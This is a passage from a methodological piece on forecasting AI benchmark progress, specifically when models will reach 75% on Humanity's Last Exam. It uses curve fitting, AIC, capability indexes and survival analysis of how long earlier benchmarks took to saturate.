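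Shorter windows give later dates, whichever ceiling she picks. Progress on the original HLE may be slowing even after the transformation allows for the bend near the top. The pattern could also be an accident of three scores from a single summer. If she uses the 53.3% that Artificial Analysis first gave Fable 5, the three-score fit reaches 75% in April 2027 instead of July. A 2.2-point correction to one model's score moves the date by three months, so the last row deserves little weight.

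The labs' own scores produce a higher curve. A logistic with c = 100%, fitted to the nine full-set records from March 2025 to June 2026, reaches 75% in December 2026. But that curve was already at 68% on 22 September, when the best text-only score was 61.4%. Steep gains in the spring of 2026 pull the curve up, and the fit includes no later scores that could lower it.

Scale AI's leaderboard allows a rough check on the speed, since it uses one grader for all 2,500 questions. Its top score was 25.32% in the update of 7 August 2025 and 46.44% in the results of 1 May 2026. The logit therefore rose by 0.107 a month, close to the 0.109 from Artificial Analysis. Extending this trend gives April 2027 with c = 100% and December 2027 with c = 80%.

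That agreement is partly luck. The 46.44% belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February. Dating the score to the release raises the speed to 0.146 a month and brings the crossing forward to early November 2026. By November the top entry on Scale AI's board was only 54.80%. With two points, dating one of them by the leaderboard's update instead of the model's release changes the forecast by more than five months.

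### Choosing between curves

Every curve fits the past with some error, and a curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets a price on each extra number. For n scores with ordinary random errors, up to a constant,

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2q

where RSS is the sum of the squared misses and q the number of quantities the forecaster estimated from the data. The lowest AIC wins. If another curve's AIC is higher by D, its relative support is e^(−D/2), so a gap of 2 leaves the loser with 37% of the winner's support and a gap of 10 with less than 1%.

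On the six HLE scores, five curves with a ceiling fixed in advance (or none at all) compare like this:

| Curve | Typical miss (points) | AIC above the best | Date for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, c = 80% | 1.0 | 0 | August 2027 |
| Gompertz, c = 100% | 1.1 | 1.7 | May 2027 |
| Gompertz, c = 80% | 1.3 | 3.7 | December 2027 |
| Straight line | 1.3 | 3.8 | March 2027 |
| Logistic, c = 100% | 1.4 | 4.8 | March 2027 |

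(The forecaster fits each S-curve after straightening it, so the AIC gaps are approximate.)

The curves in this table fit too similarly to show whether HLE's ceiling is 80%. The best curve misses by 1.0 point on average and the worst by 1.4. That difference is smaller than the noise in the scores, since chance alone typically moves a score on 2,158 questions by about a point either way. The two logistic curves stay within about a point of each other at all six dates and diverge only afterwards, in the period the forecaster needs to predict.

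David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute compared three curves on five older benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a study mainly about whether one general factor explains AI models' scores across many tests. He collected scores for 39 models up to December 2025, took the running maximum for each benchmark, and fitted a line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to it.

| Benchmark | Scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Best curve | Fitted ceiling |
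|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | |

On four of the five benchmarks, the top two curves differ by about one unit or less. For MMLU, even the straight line has 58% as much support as the logistic, although nobody expects MMLU scores to rise in a straight line indefinitely. Only GPQA Diamond and MATH show a large gap between the line and the S-curves, and for MATH the line ranks first even though it must eventually pass 100%.

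Plain AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are few scores, so statisticians add a correction of 2q(q + 1)/(n − q − 1), where n is the number of scores and q is the number of parameters. Krakauer's S-curves have four parameters and his line has two, and the size of the random error counts as one more in each case, so q is 5 for the S-curves and 3 for the line. With the eight scores for GPQA Diamond, the correction adds 30 to the logistic's AIC and 6 to the line's. The line then has the lower, and therefore better, AIC, at 35.6 against 46.7. This doesn't show that GPQA Diamond scores rise in a line. With only eight scores, the correction heavily penalizes a four-parameter curve even if it fits well, so the forecaster has to choose the shape on other grounds.

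A running maximum also breaks AIC's assumption that each score's error is independent of the others. A model enters the record series only if its score beats all earlier ones, which favours models that got lucky. Krakauer calls the sample small and the results provisional.

### Why a ceiling read off a curve is fragile

Krakauer's data on GPQA Diamond ended soon after Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9%, and the fitted curve had a ceiling of 92%. With c = 92% and x = 95%, x/(c − x) is negative and its logarithm is undefined, so a forecaster using the curve would have predicted that no model would ever reach 95%. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, within months of the paper.

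The trouble starts with what each part of an S-curve can reveal. Far below the ceiling, the logistic is almost the same as

y ≈ c × e^(−km) × e^(kt)

and only the product c × e^(−km) affects the scores. A high ceiling with a late midpoint fits exactly as well as a low ceiling with an early one. Around the middle, the curve is nearly a straight line with slope ck/4, and again a larger c can make up for a smaller k. The scores begin to pin down c only once they flatten.

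The main problem then is that record scores rise in jumps separated by flat stretches, and fitting a curve doesn't show whether a flat stretch is temporary or a ceiling. GPQA Diamond's record had risen by only 4.2 points in the eleven months before Krakauer's data ended, so the best-fitting S-curve has a ceiling just above the latest score. HumanEval had the opposite problem, because its scores had flattened so little that the fitted ceiling was 104%, which is impossible. The fitted ceiling of 94% for MMLU may well be about right, since o1's 92.3% is still below it, but the fit alone gives little reason to believe it.

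The date is most sensitive to c when the ceiling is close to the threshold. Refitting the six HLE scores with other ceilings gives:

| Ceiling | Date for 75% |
|---|---|
| 100% | March 2027 |
| 90% | April 2027 |
| 80% | August 2027 |
| 77% | January 2028 |
| 75% or lower | never |

Lowering the assumed ceiling from 100% to 90% delays the forecast date by six weeks, while lowering it from 80% to 77% delays it by almost five months. So a forecaster needs a fairly exact estimate of the probability that HLE's ceiling is below 80%, but doesn't need to know whether it is 92% or 97%. She can learn much more about that probability from experts who recheck the official answers than from the curve.

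### The dispute over S-curves

A test score has to level off because it can't exceed 100%. Other measures of AI progress have no upper limit, and people argue about whether their curves bend at all. The best known is METR's *time horizon*. METR records how long human experts need for each of 170 tasks, most of them in software, and uses these times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also considered an S-curve, but reported that the bend would lie far in the future.

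Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

Much of the disagreement between METR and Ge and colleagues comes from how they fitted their curves. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% miss on a 200-minute horizon adds 400 to the total, while a 100% miss on a two-minute horizon adds 4. Their curve therefore follows the last few models closely and is barely affected by the rest. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge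 that the comparison isn't fair because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.

They also built a model with a mechanism behind it. In simplified form,

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

with a separate S-curve for each part. The base curve covers the size of the model and its ordinary training. The reasoning curve covers training to think at length before answering, and it switches on only for models with that training. They prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points can look exponential for years, as each new technology takes over from the one that is levelling off, and then flattens after the last of them. In their fit the base curve turned in November 2024 and the reasoning curve was due to turn in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and flattens from there.

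In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania paper first in a list of S-curves that people called too early. Official forecasts of solar power come second, because they repeatedly showed installations leveling off when installations in fact kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates come third, because they repeatedly showed the fall slowing. Alexander accepts that every exponential bends eventually, but objects that people tend to place the bend at the moment of their own analysis. He points out that the next model released after the Pennsylvania paper landed well above its curve.

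The simple S-curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so one that turned in June 2025 can never reach double its value that August, when GPT-5 came out. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, which would put the ceiling below roughly seven hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same week as the paper, was about 12 hours. The two-part model is harder to judge, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the flattening wasn't due until the summer of 2026.

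Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the data could not rule out a plateau. They didn't offer a forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that, statistically, 15 models could not settle the question. But they may have been wrong to give the simple curve's inflection date as evidence that a plateau could be close.

Alexander's own default is Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Under the version he uses, a trend that has lasted a years survives another s years with probability

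a / (a + s)

He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. According to METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, far shorter than seven months. If that acceleration counts as a new trend, the current trend is only about two years old and has a 50% chance of ending within another two. Alexander recommends the rule only for people who know nothing about the causes, and says a proper model of the process would be better.

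The rule can still give a rough discount for HLE. Scores had been rising for 20 months by September 2026, and under the fit with c = 100% they would have to keep rising for another five and a half months to reach 75%. By the rule, the chance of that is 20/25.5, or 78%. Under the fit with c = 80%, the rise would have to last eleven more months, which lowers the chance to 64%. Neither figure is the probability of reaching 75% on time, because a trend can also end by speeding up.

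Alexander's argument applies to benchmarks mostly as a warning about predicting when a curve will bend. The 92% ceiling fitted to GPQA Diamond scores was the same error on a smaller scale, because the fitted curve flattened where the data ended.

### Scores close to zero

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, criticizes extrapolation in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), a piece for Epoch's newsletter. He thinks that extending past progress is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but he expects it to be far too pessimistic for tasks that AI can't do or can barely do.

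One of Erdil's examples is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't include question answering, programming or mathematics, so there was no trend to extend. When a benchmark exists but scores are tiny, a straight line fitted to them may put success decades or centuries away. Erdil would start instead from how hard the task is, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computing power and data is enough. That might help predict whether AI will ever do a task, but his own estimate spans many orders of magnitude of computing power, which is too wide to distinguish between dates a few months apart.

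HLE was at this stage in January 2025. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had scored 2.7%, and o1, released that December, had scored 8.0%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 75% in early 2032, while a logistic with c = 100% reaches it in September 2026. The record in September 2026 was 61.4%, so the logistic's date was somewhat early and the line's was years late.

The logistic fit was also lucky. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month later and scored 4.1%, moves the forecast date from September 2026 to March 2027. The two scores differ by only 1.4 points, but that is a large gap in logits when scores are near zero. The filter had also lowered all three scores, so they were a poor guide to ability.

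Erdil's objection matters little for HLE now that the top score is 61%. The line and the logistic with c = 100% give dates within a week of each other. It matters more for a new benchmark on which the best model scores 3%, where a forecaster should work in logits and allow for an error of more than a year.

### Breaks in trend

Every fit so far assumes that the speed k is constant. The clearest counterexample is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1. GPQA Diamond has scores from before and after that date, and converting them to logits removes most of the distortion near the top of the scale.

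| Period | Best score on GPQA Diamond | Logits per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Jun 2024 | 39% to 59.4% | 0.12 |
| Jun to Sep 2024 | 59.4% to 77.3% | 0.31 |
| Sep to Dec 2024 | 77.3% to 87.7% | 0.23 |
| Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | 87.7% to 91.9% | 0.04 |
| Nov 2025 to Sep 2026 | 91.9% to 96.0% | 0.08 |

The speed more than doubled for half a year and then dropped to a third of what it had been before. Some of the drop could come from a ceiling below 100%, since the logits in the table assume that 100% is reachable.

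Suppose that in June 2024 a forecaster had extended the trend in the first row. She would have expected about 67% on the day o1 scored 77.3%. She would have predicted 75% for December 2024, three months too late, and o3's 87.7% for August 2025, more than seven months too late. But she would have predicted 96% for June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached it that September, because the burst of progress was followed by a lull that nearly offset it.

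This is only one break on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that slower progress always offsets a burst. But it does suggest that a forecaster shouldn't discard all the scores from before a break and fit only the steep part. Someone who did that in December 2024, extending the pace from o1 to o3, would have expected a score of 96% by June 2025, fifteen months before it happened.

A change in trend on one benchmark also need not appear on others. Krakauer compared four tests and found that one common factor explained 92% of the differences between models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024. He had just four models for the later period and treats the result as descriptive. If it holds, reasoning training helped with some kinds of question much more than others, and a jump in mathematics scores would be weak evidence of a jump on HLE.

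HLE came out after o1, so its record scores all date from the era of reasoning models, and a curve fitted to them assumes that this era's pace will continue. With the ceiling c set to 100%, the current record of 61.4% is 0.63 logits below the 75% threshold. A single release could pass the threshold, since a step as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 on GPQA Diamond would raise the record to about 79%. If progress instead slowed to GPQA Diamond's 2025 rate, the first 75% score would not come until December 2027, even with a ceiling of 100%.

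## Forecasting through a scale that joins many benchmarks

A few scores on one test are a weak basis for a forecast, and the labs have almost stopped reporting new scores on HLE. A *capability index* places both models and benchmarks on a single scale, which its makers estimate from scores on many benchmarks. A forecaster can extend the trend in general capability on this scale, then convert the capability she expects into a score on her own benchmark. This takes one more step than fitting a curve directly to HLE scores.

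Epoch AI maintains the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

### The equation

Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, in the same units. They start from the idea that a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, except that it stays at 0% while the benchmark is far too hard and at 100% once it is far too easy. Real scores bend gradually at both ends, so they use a logistic curve instead:

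p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the expected score as a fraction and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability lets a model answer most of them, and α is large.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points.

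Taking logits turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

To find the capability that a threshold x requires, the forecaster sets p to x and solves for C:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(x / (1 − x))

She then divides the distance between this value and today's best model by the index's growth per year.

### Where the numbers come from

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This method requires benchmarks to overlap in the models they test. If models A and B both took GPQA Diamond, and B and C both took FrontierMath, the fit can compare A with C. They left out models with three or fewer scores because these provide too little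 overlap.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences C − D unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also gives the same predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in its public index.

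The current index covers 59 benchmarks, including HLE, and 264 models. Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The fit also estimates how widely scores on each benchmark scatter around the curve, so a noisy benchmark has less influence.

Some scores need correcting for lucky guesses and wrong official answers before they go into the fit. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, Epoch rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score, where the error rate is known, counts as 1. If g is the guessing score and c the ceiling, then

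adjusted score = (p − g) / (c − g)

On GPQA Diamond, where g is 25%, a score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI put the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a raw score of 30% there becomes 50%. With both corrections, the capability required for a threshold is

C = D + (1/α) × ln((x − g) / (c − x))

As with the direct fit, a threshold at or above the ceiling has no solution.

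### How much capability 75% on HLE requires

A forecaster can estimate HLE's slope and difficulty from two models whose index values and HLE scores she knows. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 make a good pair, because they are far apart on the index and neither took part in filtering HLE's questions. An edition of the index with 39 benchmarks, from Epoch AI, has o3-mini at 140.49 and GPT-5 at 149.63, both at high reasoning effort. On HLE's text-only questions, Phan and colleagues gave o3-mini 13.4%, and Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5 26.5%. In logits,

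−1.866 = α(140.49 − D)

−1.020 = α(149.63 − D)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.846 = 9.14α, so α is about 0.0925. Putting that back into either line gives D = 160.65. HLE is then nearly as gradual as WeirdML, and a model needs about 30 index points to go from 20% to 80%. With g = 0 and c = 100%, the threshold of 75% requires

C = 160.65 + 1.099/0.0925 = 172.5

An index value of 172.5 is 22.9 points above GPT-5's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts recent growth in the best index value at about 15 points a year, and a later Epoch estimate, with data to September 2026, puts it at 14. If the best value grew at these rates from GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would reach 172.5 between mid-February and late March 2027.

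The same calculation predicts a best score of 61% to 63% for 22 September 2026, the day Claude Opus 5.5 came out and scored 61.4%. The match is less impressive than it looks because the growth estimates include models released after GPT-5, and because it depends on pairing GPT-5 with o3-mini. The table shows the calculation repeated with other OpenAI models, using growth of 14.5 points a year.

| Model paired with GPT-5 | Slope | Index needed for 75% | Predicted best score, 22 Sep 2026 | Date for 75% |
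|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.163 | 162.6 | 84% | June 2026 |
| o3-mini | 0.093 | 172.5 | 62% | March 2027 |
| o3 | 0.068 | 180.8 | 52% | September 2027 |

The o1 pairing fails because HLE's filter lowered o1's score. On the index, o1 is almost equal to o3-mini, at 140.65, but it scored under 8% on HLE's text questions. This low score makes HLE look much steeper than it is, and the resulting forecast had failed by the summer of 2026.

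The o3 pairing has a different problem, which is that o3 and GPT-5 are only 5.4 index points apart, so small errors in their scores change the slope a lot. Random variation in the HLE scores alone gives that slope a standard error of about 20%, compared with 9% for the o3-mini pairing.

Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new scores arrive, and its *FAQ* says that a model's index value can change even if its own data haven't. If a later edition raised o3-mini by 1.5 points and left GPT-5 unchanged, the index needed for 75% would fall to 168.8 and the forecast date would be three months earlier. An error of that size is quite possible, because the growth rates used here come from different editions than the two index values.

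Starting from the latest record makes the forecast less sensitive to the slope. Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% is 0.63 logits below the threshold. With the slope from o3-mini and GPT-5, that gap equals 6.9 index points, or a little under six months of growth, so the forecast date is mid-March 2027. With the slope from o3 and GPT-5, it is May. If HLE's ceiling is 80%, the gap is 15.4 index points and the date moves to October 2027.

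### What the extra step adds

These dates are close to the ones from the direct fit, which gave March 2027 with a ceiling of 100% and August 2027 with a ceiling of 80%. There is a mathematical reason for that. Suppose the best model's capability rises by g points a month (from here on, g means growth), so that C = C₀ + gt. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C₀ + gt − D) = αg(t − m), where m = (D − C₀)/g

This is the same logistic curve that a one-step forecaster fits, with k = αg. For HLE, αg is 0.0925 × 14.5/12, or 0.112 logits a month. The direct fit gave 0.109.

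So when the index grows linearly, the two methods differ only in the data they use for their estimates. The one-step forecaster estimates k from six record scores. The two-step forecaster takes g from dozens of benchmarks and can estimate α from every model with an HLE score, including weak ones that never held a record. She can also notice a change of pace that HLE's own scores don't show yet.

This helps most when a benchmark falls out of use. The next few models may never be run on the original HLE, but Epoch AI will probably still give them index values, and the forecaster can convert those into the scores she would expect. If a model gets an index value of 173, she has reason to think it could score about 75%. Someone still has to run the test and publish the result, and she can't predict that from the index.

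The agreement between the methods shouldn't raise her confidence much, because both forecasts use GPT-5's score and the current record and assume steady progress. HLE is also one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

### How well the methods have predicted held-out scores

Early work predicted benchmark scores from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023, published as a paper in 2024), David Owen studied 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. He fitted S-curves to the smaller models' scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and used them to predict the larger models' scores. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of overall scores were off by 6 percentage points on average.

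Individual tasks were harder to predict. The curves predicted more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks to within 10%, but missed some by far more, because a model's ability at a single task can appear suddenly. These jumps come at different times for different tasks, so they partly cancel out in an average. HLE covers so many subjects that its total score should behave more like an aggregate than a single task. Owen also found that scores from weak models were little help in predicting when the steep part of the curve would begin.

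Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared one-step and two-step forecasts on the same data, which covered 38 language models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, including harder versions of MMLU and GPQA. Each forecast started from either a model's training compute or its release date. The one-step methods used an S-curve to predict the benchmark score directly from that input. The two-step methods first used a straight line to predict a measure of general ability, then used an S-curve to convert that measure into a score.

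They tried two measures of general ability. One was the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the model's *Elo rating* from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. As in chess, a model earns more points for beating a stronger opponent. They used each of two inputs either directly or through one of these measures, which gave six methods.

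To test the methods on data not used for fitting, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and split them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. They calculated the principal component without the benchmark they were predicting. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for frontier models only.

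| Measure in between | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Starting from release dates, the principal component cut the error by a third and Elo cut it by a quarter. But going from compute to Elo gave the worst result of all six, probably because an error in the straight line carries over into the S-curve. Compute is also hard to use now because labs rarely publish it for their best models.

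When HLE's best score is around 70%, it should rise by a little over 2 points a month. At that rate, an error of 8.2 points corresponds to three and a half months, and an error of 12.5 points to five and a half. But the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues can't show that errors on HLE would be of similar size. The backtest includes few frontier models, and some of its test windows are only two months long, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

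They then used release dates and Elo to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their central date for a score of 90% with well-tuned tools was March 2026. The 95% interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027, which is five months before the central date to eighteen months after it. Uncertainty about the growth rate makes the interval lopsided, because the waiting time is the distance left to cover divided by that rate, so halving the rate adds more time than doubling it saves.

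Work on the index itself also supports combining benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons, their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Converting the scores back to results on individual benchmarks is less accurate. Across all 38 benchmarks, their formula's typical error was about 10 points, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did equally well.

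### When the index changes speed

The accuracy of a two-step forecast depends on its growth rate. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. When they let the line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units per year.

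GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their scale and 20 points above it on Epoch AI's index, so one unit equals roughly 24 points. Growth was therefore about 8 index points a year before the bend and 16 after it. If growth returned to the earlier pace, the 6.9 points between the HLE record and 75% would take ten months, and the forecast would move from March to July 2027.

A forecaster who sees a few new models score above the trend line should raise her estimate of the growth rate only a little. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

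### Benchmarks that don't follow the index

The equation assumes that one number describes a model, so two models with the same index should have the same expected score on every benchmark. This assumption can fail when a lab trains towards a particular test. A lab that bought thousands of expert-written questions in the style of HLE and trained on them could raise its HLE score without improving much on other benchmarks. The first reported score of 75% would then come earlier than a forecast based on the index.

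Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by estimating models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that at least one large lab had reported and from benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about three index points or two to three months of progress. On HLE, an advantage of that size would raise a score of 61% to about 67%. However, random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large, so the result is weak evidence that labs train towards tests. It also doesn't rule out a large effect on one benchmark, since it averages over many.

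Models also specialise when their developers are not targeting a particular test. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra also has uneven results, as it is strong on FrontierMath but weaker on HLE.

Specialisation tends to bring a first report forward, because only the best score counts. Suppose three labs have models with the same index value, and their HLE scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the three will on average be about 4 points above the curve, which is nearly two months of progress at HLE's current pace. A forecaster who estimates the curve from ordinary models should add this advantage, but one who starts from the record has already included some of it.

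Stored knowledge may be a bigger problem when forecasting HLE scores. Many HLE questions ask for specialised facts, such as the anatomy of a hummingbird, which a model doesn't learn by getting better at long programming tasks. The index includes many newer benchmarks that test agents on such tasks, so it could keep rising at 14 points a year while scores on factual questions improve more slowly than before.

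*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tests whether a single number is enough to describe a model's ability. The researchers gave each model separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. These four scores predicted left-out benchmark results much better than a single index did. GPQA's science questions and FrontierMath helped define the scientific axis, while the agentic axis was based on benchmarks of long tasks. But the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and they had to add assumptions about how models improve to get the same four axes consistently.

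A simpler remedy is to measure capability only on benchmarks that resemble the target. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch does this for mathematics and software. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities from the chosen benchmarks alone. A forecaster could do the same for HLE with GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. If a model reached 172.5 on the general index but only 167.5 on this knowledge index, its expected HLE score would be 65%, not the 75% implied by the general index.

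Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because early scores are all low and most of the data therefore lie on the flat part of the curve. A forecaster who used the index for HLE in January 2025 would probably have predicted too late a date for a score of 75%. Ho and colleagues also suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better than using the general index, even when there are few scores, if the benchmark measures something the index doesn't capture well.

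## How long earlier benchmarks took to saturate

Curve fits and capability indexes both extend a trend. A forecaster can also look up how long earlier benchmarks had been out before a model reached a given score, and treat HLE as another member of that group, called a *reference class*.

A benchmark is *saturated* when the top models score near its ceiling and it no longer separates them. The *saturation gap* is the time from a benchmark's release to its saturation, or from one benchmark's saturation to the next one's. Organisations rarely announce that a test is saturated, so the table uses the first score of 90% as a stand-in. Besides the familiar four benchmarks, the table includes MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer choices per question.

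| Benchmark | Released | Score at release | Months to 50% | Months to 80% | Months to 90% | Months since the previous benchmark reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | 15 | 30 | 48 | |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | 33 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | 4 | 13 | 24 | 14 |
| MMLU-Pro | Jun 2024 | 72.6% | above 50% at release | at most 7 | at most 22 | at most 5 |
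| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | about 5% | at most 14 | at most 14 | 14 | at least 5 |
| HLE | Jan 2025 | 8.0% | 15 | unfinished, over 22 | unfinished, over 22 | unfinished, over 2 |

The unfinished entries are counted up to November 2026. "At most" means the crossing happened some time before the first known score above the line. The 14 months for Tier 4 end with a score on the corrected problem set, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated that month.

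The figures in the MATH and MMLU-Pro rows come mainly from the benchmarks' papers and developers' announcements. Google's Minerva passed 50% on MATH in June 2022 using a vote over many answers, and Google's Gemini Ultra did so with a single answer in December 2023. OpenAI's o1 then scored 94.8% on a 500-problem subset, so the record passed 80% and 90% at the same time. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek's R1 scored 84.0% in January 2025, and the top models had reached about 91% by spring 2026, according to Codesota.

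Some of these dates depend on who ran the test. Models took four months to reach 50% on GPQA Diamond if we use Anthropic's own score of 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI lists the same model at 47%, in which case a later model would have been the first to reach 50%.

Codesota also claims that each of HLE's predecessors held out for one to two years. Its own dates for MMLU contradict this.

### Keeping the unfinished cases

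HLE scores have not reached 80% after 22 months, so its waiting time is a *censored observation*, meaning that the forecaster knows only a lower bound. An ordinary average would be too short whether it left HLE out or counted its wait as 22 months. Leaving it out would bias the average because slow benchmarks are the most likely to still be below 80%, and 22 months is less than the real wait.

Benchmarks that have not yet saturated can make up nearly half of a sample. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the published scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 52 benchmarks up to August 2025. No model had reached 80% on 25 of them.

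Deveci and Ataman report that 60% of the unfinished benchmarks dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. They take this as a sign of rapid saturation and conclude that models have passed nearly all the benchmarks from before 2025. But recent benchmarks would make up most of the unfinished group at any steady pace of saturation, because models have had less time to pass them. Ten of the unfinished benchmarks also came out before 2025. At most 37 of the 52 benchmarks can be that old, so models had yet to pass at least 27% of the older ones, which is too many to support "nearly all".

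Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles waiting times with censored cases. Medical researchers use it because some patients are still alive when a study ends. Its basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the share of cases still waiting after time t:

S(t) = Π (1 − d/n)

The product runs over every time up to t when at least one benchmark reached the threshold. For each such time, d is the number of benchmarks that reached it then, and n is the number still below it and under observation just before. A censored benchmark counts towards n until observation of it ends, then drops out without lowering S.

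The calculation for 80%, with each "at most" taken at face value, goes as follows.

| Month | What happens | n | 1 − d/n | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | MMLU-Pro reaches 80% | 6 | 5/6 | 0.83 |
| 13 | GPQA Diamond reaches 80% | 5 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| 14 | FrontierMath Tier 4 reaches 80% | 4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 22 | HLE leaves, still below 80% | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 30 | MMLU reaches 80% | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 42 | MATH reaches 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

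Half of the benchmarks were still below 80% after 14 months. Excluding HLE would lower that share to 40%. Counting HLE as having reached 80% in month 22, when it had not, would lower the estimated share still below 80% at that point from 50% to 33%.

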